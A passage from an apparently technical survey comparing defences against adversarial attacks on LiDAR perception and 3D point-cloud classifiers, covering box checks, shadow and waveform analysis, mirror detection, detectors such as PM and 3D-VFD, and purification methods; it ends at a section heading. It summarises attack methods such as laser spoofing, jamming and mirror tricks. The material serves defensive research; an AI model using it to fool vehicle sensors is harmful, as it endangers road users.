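A box check depends on the quality of the victim's boxes. Sun and colleagues traced the attacks that still got past CARLO to boxes that didn't fit the injected car well. But a box check can also correct the victim's ordinary mistakes. CARLO rejected some boxes unrelated to any attack, such as one around a flower bed that the network had labelled as a car. With CARLO, PointPillars' average precision on moderately difficult cars rose from 76.9% to 78.6%.

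### When there is no box

A hidden car has no box, so CARLO and Shadow-Catcher have nothing to test. This gap is serious because hiding an object is more likely to cause a fatal collision than adding a false one, according to *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026). The paper distinguishes two forms of hiding attack. A point-level attack shifts or adds a few points so that the network misses an object that is still in the scan. A frustum-level attack disrupts every point in a section of the view.

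In the second form, the attacker fires rapid pulses while the sensor scans the target's direction, which drowns out the real returns. Zhang and colleagues simulated this in *ATLAS* by removing 90% to 100% of the points in sectors 10° to 60° wide. They counted a car as hidden if no predicted box overlapped it enough. When launched, the attack hid the target 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the network and sector width, while injection succeeded at most 54% of the time.

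Some victim networks combine several scans but rely mostly on the newest. Against one network that uses four scans, attacking only the newest hid the car about 47% of the time, compared with about 15% for attacking only the three older scans.

If the object is still in the scan, its shadow can reveal it. Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, reverse Shadow-Catcher's approach by searching first for empty areas on the road ahead and then for the obstacle that caused each one. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) describes the second step as collecting the points between the sensor and the shadow. This method works without the victim network because it doesn't need a bounding box.

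It should do much worse against a frustum-level attack, which leaves few or no points to collect. The gap would be suspicious, but it is weak evidence. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues made false shadows with materials that a LiDAR measures badly. An attacker could use such materials to suggest obstacles that don't exist.

Earlier scans can also provide evidence of a hidden object. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to notice a car that vanishes abruptly. But its matching rule starts from the victim network's boxes, so a defender would have to add a test for predicted cars that have no box. ADoPT would currently need a similar addition, because it searches for new clusters and not for missing ones. You et al. also acknowledge that 3D-TC2 would fail if the object was hidden from the moment it came into range, because the object would never enter the history.

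### Checking the raw signal

Rapid pulses can also scramble a section of the scan instead of emptying it. The points there become almost random, and ordinary noise filters can't recover the objects. But for each direction, the sensor first records a waveform, which shows how the strength of the incoming light changes over time. It normally keeps only a peak, often one of the attacker's, and discards the rest.

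*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the discarded part of the waveform. Many modern LiDARs fire several lasers at the same instant. A pulse that appears at the same moment in many of the resulting waveforms is probably false, because the attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor and reaches many receivers at once. For example, if two lasers hit objects 15 and 30 metres away, the real reflections arrive after 100 and 200 nanoseconds, one at each receiver, but a false pulse at 150 nanoseconds reaches both.

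In simulations by Yoshida and colleagues, subtracting the average waveform recovered fewer than half of the points. Their network, PULSAR-Net, learns to label each moment of a waveform as background, reflection or attack. It then suppresses the attack and picks the peak again, which recovered at least 82% of the points when the sensor fired several lasers at once. In tests with a real sensor and attack, PULSAR-Net restored 92% of the hidden vehicles when the sensor was stationary and 73% when the sensor was moving. It processes about 32 scans per second on a high-end graphics card. Yoshida and colleagues did not measure how often it creates false objects during driving.

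PULSAR-Net repairs scans rather than rejecting them. Yoshida and colleagues propose switching it on only after a separate detector has found an attack. They cite the detector in *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), which they credit with a success rate of at least 90% at cruising speed. Like PULSAR-Net, that detector analyses the raw waveform. Neither method needs the victim network, so both can work even when it outputs no box. But commercial LiDARs typically don't release the waveform, as *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) notes, and Yoshida and colleagues had to develop their sensor with a manufacturer.

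Sensor makers have also made injection harder by varying the timing of the pulses and giving them a recognisable pattern. Bouferroum and colleagues say this makes precisely timed injection impractical, but the 2024 survey reports success rates above 35% despite varied timing. Yoshida and colleagues find that none of these measures stops jamming. Box checks guard against injection, so if injection becomes rare, they will address a less important attack than jamming.

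### Mirrors

A check on the signal can't help if the signal is genuine. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used mirrors to add objects to a scan or remove them, without firing a laser of their own. A roadside mirror reflects the vehicle's own pulses to a real object and back. The sensor computes positions as if the pulses travelled in a straight line, so it places a copy of the object behind the mirror.

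MirrorGuard, the defence by Bouferroum and colleagues, searches each scan for large, flat, upright surfaces that might be mirrors. It then looks for groups of points that lie behind such a surface, in the same direction from the sensor. A mirror is opaque, so no pulse could have reached those places directly. The mirrored copy of an object should also be dim, because the light loses strength at the mirror twice. If the mirror reflects half the light each time, a quarter would remain. MirrorGuard confirms the finding over several scans and then deletes the points, which protects the occupancy grid as well as the victim network. It uses neither bounding boxes nor a trained model.

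On nine recordings of real mirror attacks, the method removed 96.3% of the copied object's points, and 98.3% of the points it removed were false. It took 59 ms per scan on an ordinary processor. In simulated drives without the method, the vehicle stopped for the copy and was hit from behind by a following car. Neither happened when the method was used in drives with the original attack.

Bouferroum and colleagues hold back all points in the direction of a suspected mirror until the check is complete. At ten scans per second, this takes about 0.7 seconds plus processing time, so points from a real pedestrian in that direction would reach the victim network late. The vehicle in the recordings moves at about 8 km/h and travels less than two metres in 0.7 seconds, but at 50 km/h it would travel almost ten. MirrorGuard covers only mirrors that add objects, not those that hide them.

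## Which kind of detector catches more, and what do false alarms cost?

Zhu and colleagues' paper on 3D-VFD appears to contain the only direct comparison of the two kinds of detector on clouds of single objects. They attacked PointNet in six ways, including shifting, adding and dropping points, and compared 3D-VFD with three versions of PM. Each version perturbed the clouds differently, but all three used SIV, the variance of the class scores over the perturbed copies. 3D-VFD had the highest AUROC for every type of attack, though it did poorly on dropped points.

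Each team's results for its own detector suggest the opposite ranking. Zhu and colleagues reported 3D-VFD's accuracy on equal numbers of benign and adversarial clouds. Averaging the share of attacks PM caught and the share of benign clouds it accepted gives the same measure. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PM caught 80.78% of shifted clouds at a 10% false alarm rate, so its accuracy was (80.78 + 90) / 2, or 85.4%.

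| Attack | PM, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 3D-VFD, tested by Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Adding 32 points | 92.6% | 77.0% |
| Dropping | 83.8% (40 points) | 52.7% (50 points) |

The results for dropped points are the hardest to reconcile. In the direct comparison, PM did worse than 52.7% accuracy, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 if a detector's scores for benign and adversarial clouds are normally distributed with equal variance. Yet Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.934 for PM with 40 points dropped.

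### Why the tests disagree

Some differences between the tests are too small to explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues picked the best perturbation for each attack, and their figure of 0.934 excludes the benign clouds that PointNet misclassifies. But with the worst of the three perturbations and all the benign clouds, PM's AUROC was still 0.871 for 40 dropped points. It was 0.905 for 20, so dropping another ten points should not matter much either.

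The strength of the perturbation could have a larger effect. Noise that is too strong makes benign clouds unsteady too. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the strength to the type of attack but published no results for mismatched strengths.

Dropping attacks also vary in strength. With 200 points dropped, PointNet's accuracy was 67.6% under the attack by Zhang and colleagues but 44.3% under the one by Zheng and colleagues. The stronger attack would probably be harder for PM to detect.

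The definition of an adversarial cloud may matter most. Dropping 40 points fooled PointNet on only about 12% of the shapes it had classified correctly, and Zhang and colleagues excluded the failed attempts from their detection test. A test that counted every altered cloud as adversarial would include the other 88%, which PointNet still classifies correctly and PM should score much like benign clouds. If PM could not distinguish these from benign clouds at all, its AUROC would be 0.12 × 0.934 + 0.88 × 0.5, or about 0.55. That is close to the level the direct comparison implies, but it is only a guess that failed attacks caused the poor result.

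3D-VFD also had an advantage in the direct comparison because, unlike PM, it was trained on examples of the attack it had to detect. To reflect the situation of a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect, it would be fairer to train 3D-VFD on one attack and test it on another.

No one seems to have independently replicated either detector. This is part of a wider problem in the field. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (2023) notes that most studies use substantially different datasets, attack budgets and measures. 3D-VFD's weakness on dropped points is fairly credible because its own developers reported it. It is still unclear which detector is better at finding shifted and added points.

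### Stronger attacks help one detector and hurt the other

The early version of 3D-VFD became more accurate as attacks grew stronger. Zhu measured its error as the average of the false alarm rate and the share of attacks missed, so random guessing would give an error of 50%.

| Attack | Weakest version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|
| Shifting along the gradient | 9.0% (size limit 1) | 3.4% (size limit 3) |
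| Adding separate points | 19.2% (100 points) | 8.3% (200 points) |
| Adding clusters of points | 27.5% (1 cluster) | 19.3% (3 clusters) |
| Dropping points | 34.3% (40 points) | 23.4% (80 points) |

PM showed the reverse trend for shifting and dropping, probably because the victim's scores stabilize as a cloud moves deeper into the wrong class. Strengthening an attack to get past PM may therefore make it easier for a geometric detector to catch, so a defender could run both detectors, although their false alarms would add up.

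The early version's success with dropped points may come partly from a flaw in the test, because the detector could pick up the lower density of the attacked clouds instead of damage to their shape. Zhu does not describe matching the number of points, so the benign clouds presumably had 1,024 and the attacked ones as few as 944. The early version was right about 71% of the time with 60 points dropped. When Zhu and colleagues later matched the point counts, 3D-VFD was right only 52.7% of the time with 50 dropped. A difference in point counts can't explain the trend for shifting, which leaves the number of points unchanged.

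Zhu also tested attacks that place a whole miniature object beside the original. The detector's error was 38% to 40% when the added object was an airplane, chair or bed. The surfaces of a small airplane look normal, and only its presence next to something like a bottle is odd. Attacks that deform large parts of an object were also hard to detect, with errors of 29% to 44%. Zhang and colleagues did not test PM on either kind of attack.

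### Running costs

3D-VFD takes 0.79 seconds to process a cloud of 1,024 points and 2.39 seconds, about three times as long, for one of 2,048. If each further doubling also tripled the time, a cloud of 4,096 points would take about seven seconds.

The computation PM needs depends on the number of copies, M, and on the victim network. With M = 100, the victim must classify 100 copies of every input in addition to the original. If it classified them one at a time, PM would be slower than 3D-VFD on a 1,024-point cloud only if each run took more than 7.9 milliseconds. A graphics card can also process many copies at once, so PM may well be faster for a small network like PointNet. With a large network or a paid outside service, the extra runs could be far slower or more expensive than 3D-VFD's geometric calculations.

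Both detectors spend most of this effort on benign inputs. If one input in 1,000 is an attack that shifts points, and PM catches 61.34% of such attacks using 100 copies per input, it runs the victim network about 163,000 extra times for each attack caught. 3D-VFD would need about 16 minutes of computing per attack caught if it caught 80.3%.

3D-VFD also needs training examples of each attack, but perhaps not many. When Zhu increased the early version's training set from 150 to 550 benign clouds, each paired with an adversarial counterpart, the error on shifted clouds fell only from 5.1% to 4.3%.

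### Does the system do better with PM than without it?

A detector can have a high AUROC and still make the system worse. Robust accuracy with detection measures this better because it counts rejecting a clean input as an error, just like missing an attack.

The results that Zhang and colleagues published are enough to estimate this figure for PM. For 40 dropped points and a false alarm rate of 10%, the calculation has three terms:

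- PointNet classifies 89.20% of clean shapes correctly.
- PM rejects a tenth of those clean shapes, which costs 8.92 percentage points.
- The attack lowers PointNet's accuracy from 89.20% to 78.89%, so it fools the network on 10.31% of shapes. PM misses 22.44% of these attacks, which costs another 2.31 points.

The result is 89.20 − 8.92 − 2.31, or about 78.0%. Without any detector, it would be 78.89%.

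The 78.0% is a lower bound for this attack because the calculation subtracts a shape twice if PM rejects its clean version and misses its attacked version. If this happened with every missed attack, the figure would be 80.3%. PM therefore changes the result by between −0.9 and +1.4 percentage points. These bounds may not hold for other attacks, including a better attack that drops the same number of points.

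The same calculation gives these lower bounds for the other attacks, in percent:

| Attack | No detector | PM, 5% false alarms | PM, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting, Chamfer distance 0.02 | 59.2 | 73.1 | 74.5 |
| Dropping 20 points | 83.9 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| Dropping 40 points | 78.9 | 80.0 | 78.0 |
| Adding 32 points | 83.2–84.3 | 84.3–84.4 | 80.0 |

(The ranges for added points reflect three different limits on how far the new points could lie from the object.)

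PM clearly does more good than harm only against the shifting attack, which fools PointNet on 30% of shapes. At a false alarm rate of 10%, PM catches attacks on 24.2% of shapes and loses 8.9% to false alarms, a net gain of at least 15 percentage points.

Dropping 20 points fools the network on only 5.3% of shapes. Even a detector that caught every attack, if it had a 10% false alarm rate, would reject more correctly classified clean shapes than adversarial shapes that fool the network. PM's AUROC is higher for this attack than for shifting (0.952 against 0.938), so a defender who relied on AUROC would misjudge where PM is useful.

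By the same logic, PM could be valuable against the stronger shifting attack even though it detects that attack less well. At a Chamfer distance of 0.05, PointNet's accuracy is 9.3%. If PM caught only half of the successful attacks at a false alarm rate of 10%, accuracy would rise to at least 40%. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the actual detection rate.

3D-VFD's figure would be lower if both its error rates were 19.7%. Against a shifting attack that fools PointNet on 30% of shapes, its robust accuracy would then be at least 65.7%, compared with 74.5% for PM. A different threshold might improve this result, and the comparison assumes that 3D-VFD would do equally well against the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

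### When attacks are rare

Robust accuracy with detection is measured as if an attacker tried to attack every shape. In ordinary use, nearly all inputs may be benign, in which case most of a detector's rejections are false alarms.

Suppose a system receives a million clouds and one in 1,000 is a successful shifting attack. With a detection rate of 61.34% and a false alarm rate of 5%, PM would reject:

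- 613 of the 1,000 adversarial clouds
- 49,950 of the 999,000 benign clouds

Only 613 of the 50,563 rejections, about 1.2%, would be correct. For each attack it caught, the system would reject 81 benign clouds. That is worthwhile only if letting an attack through does at least 81 times as much harm as rejecting a benign cloud. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, PM would be worth using only when attacks made up more than about 7.5% of the inputs.

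The true share of correct rejections would probably be even lower, because PM rejects benign clouds more often when PointNet misclassifies them. With the overall false alarm rate of 9.9% from the earlier example, 0.6% of rejections would be correct. For 3D-VFD, with error rates of 19.7%, the share would be 0.4%.

A stricter threshold would make a larger share of PM's rejections correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, even if the detection rate stayed the same. But halving the false alarm rate from 10% to 5% already lowers PM's detection rate from 80.78% to 61.34%, and going down to 0.06% would presumably lower it much further. The ModelNet40 test set is also too small to measure such a low rate, because PointNet correctly classifies about 2,200 of its shapes, and 0.06% of those is one or two clouds.

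How much harm a rejection does depends on what the system does next. A robot that rejects a cloud could scan the object again, which may help if a burst of sensor noise caused the rejection. It would help less with a stool that looks like a chair, because PM would probably reject the new scan too. If an attacker had physically altered the object, the new scan could also be adversarial.

### Sensor noise and real scans

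All the false alarm rates above come from clean synthetic shapes. *ModelNet40-E* (2025) points out that models trained only on such shapes often struggle with real sensor data. The noise and gaps in real scans can also resemble attacks. Zhang and colleagues designed their dropping attack with hidden points in mind, and their adding attack as an extreme form of sensor noise. They also describe PM as a way to detect "noisy sensing data" as well as attacks. A defender who wants to discard bad scans might welcome some rejections of noisy benign scans, but these are false alarms for anyone who needs an answer for every benign object.

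Researchers could measure the problem with two sets of deliberately damaged clouds. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) introduced ModelNet40-C, which is 75 times the size of the clean test set it comes from. The similarly named ModelNet-C, from *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022), applies seven kinds of damage. Most of them resemble attacks, except that the changes are random instead of chosen by an attacker. For example, "jitter" moves every point at random, and "drop local" removes several patches of neighbouring points.

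Both benchmarks measure how well networks classify damaged clouds. Nobody appears to have published false alarm rates for PM or 3D-VFD on either one, so the table gives predictions based on how the detectors work, with PointNet as the victim network.

| Damage to a benign cloud | False alarms from PM | False alarms from 3D-VFD |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every point | Few more, while PointNet tolerates the noise | Many more, because the whole surface becomes rough |
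| Points missing at random | Few more | Some more, because the spacing changes |
| Whole patches missing | More if important parts are gone | Few more |
| Random points added around the object | More if the points change the pooled features | More, because the points disturb their surroundings |
| Small rotation | Many more, because PointNet is sensitive to rotation | Hardly any more |

The prediction for PM and rotation has the most support, because small random rotations doubled the share of shapes that PointNet misclassified. If PM rejected 5% of the correctly classified clouds and half of the misclassified ones, its false alarm rate would rise from 9.9% to 15.1%. Rotation doesn't change the angles and curvatures that 3D-VFD compares, because it turns an object and its smoothed copy together.

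3D-VFD's failure to detect dropped points could mean fewer false alarms on real scans. These scans regularly lack whole regions because one object hides part of another, and a detector that misses gaps made by an attacker is also unlikely to flag natural ones.

Tests on real scans would be more convincing than either benchmark. ScanObjectNN has 2,902 scans of real objects in 15 categories, with background points and hidden parts. Some of these categories, such as chairs, desks and sofas, also appear in ModelNet40 (*Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing*, 2023). A researcher could set each detector's threshold on ModelNet40 and count how many real scans of the shared categories it rejects.

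If the false alarm rate turned out to be too high, a defender could reset PM's threshold using only benign scans. That would restore the intended rate, but PM would miss more attacks if noisy scans often had high SIV. Retraining 3D-VFD would require real scans and attacked versions of them, but it might learn to tell sensor noise from an attack, which a new threshold alone can't do.

### The trade-offs side by side

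| | PM (victim-dependent) | 3D-VFD (victim-free) |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted and added points | AUROC of 0.94–0.98 at best, but behind 3D-VFD in the direct comparison | Accuracy of 77–80% |
| Dropped points | AUROC above 0.93 at best, but behind 3D-VFD in the direct comparison | Close to chance |
| Stronger attacks | Harder to detect if they shift or drop points | Generally easier to detect, judging by the early version |
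| Access to the victim | Class scores for every copy | None |
| Cost per input | M extra runs of the victim | 0.79 s for 1,024 points, 2.39 s for 2,048 |
| Preparation | Choose a perturbation, then set a threshold from benign clouds | Train on benign and adversarial pairs for each attack |
| Likely false alarms | Objects near a class boundary, rotated objects | Noisy or rough surfaces |

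## Why not repair the input instead of rejecting it?

A rejected point cloud gets no label, even if nobody has tampered with it. Purification avoids this by repairing every cloud before the victim network classifies it. Every cloud then gets a label, but the network no longer receives the original points.

### Removing points

The simplest repair is to delete points at random, as PM's random sampling does, and classify what remains. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested this by deleting 500 of 1,024 points. A targeted shifting attack had cut PointNet's accuracy to 0.7%, and random deletion raised it to 64.7%. On clean clouds, deletion lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 83.0%.

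Statistical outlier removal (SOR) deletes points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. For each point it computes d_i, the average distance to the k nearest neighbours, and keeps the point only if

d_i < d̄ + α · σ

where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole cloud. Zhou and colleagues used k = 2 and α = 1.1. Suppose a cloud has ten points, nine with d_i = 0.04 and one with 0.14. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.03, so the threshold is 0.083 and SOR deletes only the last point.

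Against the same shifting attack, SOR raised accuracy to 81.4%, because the attack leaves some points well off the surface. SOR sets its threshold relative to each cloud, so it also deletes points from clean ones. If the distances were normally distributed, it would delete 13.6% of the points, or about 139 of 1,024. Even so, PointNet's accuracy on clean clouds fell only to 86.5%.

Defences that delete points slightly increase the damage from an attack that drops points. After an attack dropped 200 points, PointNet's accuracy was 39.1% without a defence, 36.8% with SOR and 35.1% with random deletion.

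### Rebuilding the surface

DUP-Net follows SOR with an upsampling network, which has learned from 3D models to spread extra points evenly over a surface. The victim then receives a cloud two or four times as dense. This raised accuracy against the shifting attack a little further, to 84.5%, but only to 43.7% with 200 points dropped. Upsampling without SOR reached 48.1%. (Sun and colleagues, who defeated GvG-PointNet++, also broke DUP-Net in every attempt with an attack designed for it.)

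Wu, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *IF-Defense*, noticed that DUP-Net's new points all land near existing ones, so a large hole stays open. Their method uses an implicit function network, which takes a code summarising the whole shape and outputs the probability that any given location is inside the object. The network learned from complete objects, so it can often predict the surface of an incomplete one.

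IF-Defense first runs SOR and computes the shape code. It then moves the points in 200 small steps to reduce

L = L_G + λ · L_D

L_G is lowest when the points lie on the predicted surface, so minimising it pulls stray points back to it. L_D penalises points that crowd their nearest neighbours. This evens out points that an attacker has slid along the surface, which SOR can easily miss.

Wu and colleagues compared these methods on ModelNet40. The table shows PointNet's accuracy in percent. The "neighbour-aware" attack shifts points but keeps them close to their neighbours, so that they don't become outliers.

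| Defence | Clean | Shifting | Adding | Neighbour-aware | Dropping 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 40.2 |
| Random removal | 87.4 | 77.5 | 76.3 | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| SOR | 87.9 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 76.6 | 42.6 |
| DUP-Net | 87.8 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 80.3 | 46.9 |
| IF-Defense | 87.6 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 64.6 |

The last row requires a victim trained on restored clouds as well as ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues trained the victims this way because networks trained only on ordinary clouds lost up to 5% of their accuracy on clean inputs after IF-Defense had processed them. A customer of a remote service could run IF-Defense but couldn't retrain the service's network.

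Repair methods produce quite different clouds. For a cloud with 200 points dropped, Naderi and Bajić show that SOR returns a sparse cloud, DUP-Net a much denser one, and IF-Defense a smooth and nearly even one. Density matters to DGCNN because it builds graphs of neighbouring points. In Wu and colleagues' tests, DUP-Net lowered DGCNN's accuracy on clean clouds from 91.5% to 53.5%.

Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *PointDP*, used a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic shapes by removing a little of the noise at each step. PointDP first adds Gaussian noise to the incoming cloud x:

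x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength. The noise should drown out the attacker's small, precise changes but leave the overall shape. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided by a code computed from the incoming cloud. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, while too much erases details of the object. Averaged over six victim networks, accuracy under attack was 75.9%, and accuracy on clean clouds fell by 4.9 percentage points.

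### Repairs that consult the victim

All of these methods can run without the victim network, as 3D-VFD does. *Segments-aware universal adversarial perturbations purification on 3D point cloud classifiers* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness, because the repair can't take into account which points caused the wrong answer. Several newer methods do use the victim network, in different ways.

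Li, Lu and colleagues, in *PointCVaR* (2024), remove outliers according to their influence on the victim instead of their distance from other points. The risk of point i is

r_i = ‖∂S/∂x_i‖

where S combines the victim's classification loss with a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced. The full method averages this risk over the coordinates and several layers of point features. It needs the victim's gradients for every input, so it requires more access than PM. The fast version deletes the riskiest 8% of points at once, and a slower one deletes 5% over 20 rounds, recalculating the risk each time.

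Against one attack on PointNet that adds points, the fast version of PointCVaR reached 88.7% accuracy and SOR reached 84.9%. The difference was far larger for a backdoor triggered by a small sphere of points. Accuracy was 4.1% with SOR, because points inside a compact sphere have close neighbours, and 85.7% with the slower version of PointCVaR. Attacks that drop points remain a problem, since replacing SOR with PointCVaR inside DUP-Net raised accuracy only from 61.1% to 62.7%.

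PointCVaR could also provide a new detection score. Li and colleagues found that the average risk of the riskiest 1% of points was generally higher in clouds with added noise or attack points than in the clean versions. A defender could reject clouds where this average is high, although Li and colleagues used the finding only to justify deleting points.

KNN-Defense, by Jamali, Mahdizadeh Sani and colleagues (2025), in *KNN-Defense*, leaves the cloud alone and replaces the victim's answer. It works in three steps:

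1. Run the victim on the incoming cloud and take its internal feature vector.
2. Find the k training clouds with the most similar feature vectors (k = 5 for PointNet).
3. Average the victim's class scores for those training clouds and return the top class.

KNN-Defense works well against attacks that drop points. With 200 points removed, PointNet's accuracy was 27.1% without a defence, 54.5% with IF-Defense and 74.6% with KNN-Defense. This is probably because the attack pushes the features just over a class boundary, where most of the nearest training clouds still belong to the true class. KNN-Defense did worse when an attack distorted the features more. Against the neighbour-aware attack on PointNet++, it reached about 64%, compared with 89% for IF-Defense. It also lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean clouds from 88.1% to 83.6%.

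Gao and colleagues defend against universal perturbations, which are fixed sets of changes that fool the network on almost any object. Their method uses the victim's gradients to find connected segments in influential regions of the cloud. It then transplants each suspicious segment onto several clean clouds. If the victim misclassifies most of those clouds, the segment is probably adversarial, and the method deletes it. Accuracy on ModelNet40 averaged 76.35% over four victims and several attacks.

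The transplant test is a victim-dependent detector for parts of a cloud. Like PM, it must run the victim many extra times for each input. It should be less useful against an ordinary attack, whose changes are tailored to one object and may have no effect on another.

### APC: learning a counter-perturbation

APC (Adversarial Point Counterattack), the 2026 method by Jung and colleagues, needs the victim only during training. A small network examines each point together with its nearest neighbours and a summary of the whole cloud. It then outputs a shift in x, y and z for every point, called a counter-perturbation. The repaired cloud is

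x̃ = x′ + C

where x′ is the incoming cloud after SOR and C contains the shifts. If an attacker moved a point 0.03 to the right, the ideal shift is 0.03 to the left.

APC learns from pairs of clean and attacked clouds. The victim stays fixed while APC adjusts its own parameters to reduce three losses:

- the victim's classification error on the repaired cloud
- the Chamfer distance from the repaired cloud to the clean original
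- the squared difference between the victim's features for the repaired cloud and for the original

The first and third losses require the victim's gradients. With the classification loss alone, PointNet's average accuracy under attack was 83.6%, and adding the other two raised it to 84.7%. Jung and colleagues don't report a version trained without any victim, so the total contribution of victim access is unknown.

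The choice of training attacks mattered more. Versions trained on a single attack reached 86.2% against that attack but 74.8% against the others. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the final version on three attacks: the neighbour-aware attack, one that hides its changes in complicated parts of the surface, and a dropping attack. They tested it on these and eight more. On ScanObjectNN, they used seven attacks, a slightly different training mix and a version of the dataset without background points.

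The table gives their results for PointNet, in percent, with running times per cloud where they reported them.

| Defence | ModelNet40, attacked | ModelNet40, clean | ScanObjectNN, attacked | ScanObjectNN, clean | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 87.6 | 9.4 | 80.4 | – |
| Random removal | 55.7 | 86.1 | 61.2 | 78.3 | – |
| SOR | 65.8 | 86.3 | 69.4 | 79.7 | – |
| DUP-Net | 72.3 | 85.5 | 71.6 | 79.1 | 0.3 s |
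| IF-Defense | 80.6 | 84.8 | 42.2 | 43.3 | 3.2 s |
| APC | 84.7 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 80.6 | 0.002 s |

APC also had the highest average among these methods on the other two victim networks. On ModelNet40 it reached 84.9% for PointNet++ and 83.4% for DGCNN, against 82.3% and 81.4% for IF-Defense. These leads are modest, and APC's bigger advantages over IF-Defense are its speed and its performance on real scans.

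Even without an attack, IF-Defense nearly halved PointNet's accuracy on ScanObjectNN. Jamali and colleagues used a different victim and saw a smaller fall, from 76.7% to 59.9%. The surface network in the original IF-Defense learned from complete synthetic objects, so it may fill in a partial scan with the wrong shape.

The running times are less certain than the accuracies. For the same type of IF-Defense, Wu and colleagues measured 1.0 second and Jamali and colleagues measured 0.03 seconds. Jamali and colleagues also list DUP-Net as five times faster than SOR, even though DUP-Net starts with SOR. Still, APC has only 0.2 million parameters and runs once per cloud, so it should be much faster than a method that adjusts the points 200 times.

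Once trained, APC can protect a network it has never seen. Jung and colleagues tested this on attacks made against the new network:

| APC trained with | Used to protect | APC | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | PointNet++ | 83.1 | 82.3 |
| PointNet | DGCNN | 81.5 | 81.4 |
| PointNet++ | PointNet | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| PointNet++ | DGCNN | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| DGCNN | PointNet | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| DGCNN | PointNet++ | 83.0 | 82.3 |

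These are average accuracies under attack on ModelNet40, in percent. IF-Defense beat APC in both transfers to PointNet, although Jung and colleagues describe APC as consistently better than the older methods in this test. On ScanObjectNN, APC beat all four older methods in every transfer. A customer who can't access a remote service's network could therefore train APC on a substitute and lose relatively little accuracy.

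The methods differ in the access they need while in use:

| Method | Needs from the victim for each input | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| SOR, DUP-Net, IF-Defense, PointDP | Nothing | The cloud |
| APC | Nothing (gradients during training) | The cloud |
| KNN-Defense | Internal features | The answer |
| PointCVaR | Gradients | The cloud |
| Gao and colleagues' purifier | Gradients and many extra runs | The cloud |

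### Retraining the victim

Robust training changes the network rather than the input. In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks succeed because the features of different classes overlap. They replace the network's last layer with one direction per class, spaced so that every pair is equally far apart (about 91.5° for 40 classes). Training pulls each object's features towards the direction of its class and away from the most similar wrong class, while the whole set of directions can rotate to suit the data. Over five attacks on ModelNet40, DGCNN's average accuracy rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, compared with 46.9% for the best competing defence. PointNet also became slightly more accurate on clean clouds. However, the defender must retrain every network they want to protect. These figures don't show whether 3D-ANC is better than APC, because Huang and colleagues used different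 attack settings and twice as many points per cloud. SOR averaged 45.6% on PointNet in their tests but 65.8% in those by Jung and colleagues.

### Repair or rejection?

Repair currently loses fewer correct answers. APC lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean clouds by one percentage point, whereas a detector that rejects 5% of correctly classified clouds lowers it by about 4.4. Even a detector that caught every attack would have to reject no more than 3.3% of those clouds to keep robust accuracy with detection at 84.7%, the average accuracy of PointNet with APC under attack. PM and 3D-VFD are nowhere near that. (APC's own figure on that measure could be somewhat below 84.7%, since errors on clean clouds count too.)

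Rejection is better than repair when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. With APC, PointNet gives a wrong label for 13.4% of clean clouds, and nothing marks those labels as doubtful. If PM rejects 5% of correctly classified clouds and half of the misclassified ones, as in the earlier example, the system gives a wrong label for 6.2% of clean clouds and no label for 10.6%. On clean clouds, PM is therefore better if a wrong label is more than about 1.5 times as harmful as a missing one.

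Dropped points are the hardest case for repair because the cloud no longer contains the information they carried. IF-Defense tried to restore an airplane's missing nose by extending the front of the fuselage, and APC can only move the surviving points into the gap. Both rely on what objects usually look like. If an attacker removes the back of a chair, the remaining points may fit a stool equally well, and a method that always added a back would wrongly add one to real stools.

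Which points are missing matters more than how many. After Wu and colleagues removed 800 of 1,024 points at random, IF-Defense restored PointNet's accuracy to 82.4%. When an attacker chose just 200 points to remove, IF-Defense restored it to only 64.6%. A detector only has to recognize that points are missing, without reconstructing them, but 3D-VFD largely fails to do this.

Changing coordinates can also cause problems after classification. A robot that has recognised a cup may use the same points to work out where to grip it, and a repaired point is an estimate rather than a measurement. The robot could keep the original cloud for gripping, but if that cloud was attacked, its coordinates are wrong too.

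A defender could combine the two approaches by repairing only the clouds that a detector flags. A false alarm would then slightly alter a benign cloud instead of rejecting it, and all other benign clouds would stay unchanged. However, any attack the detector missed would reach the victim network unrepaired.

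## Do the detectors hold against new attacks and against attackers who know of them?

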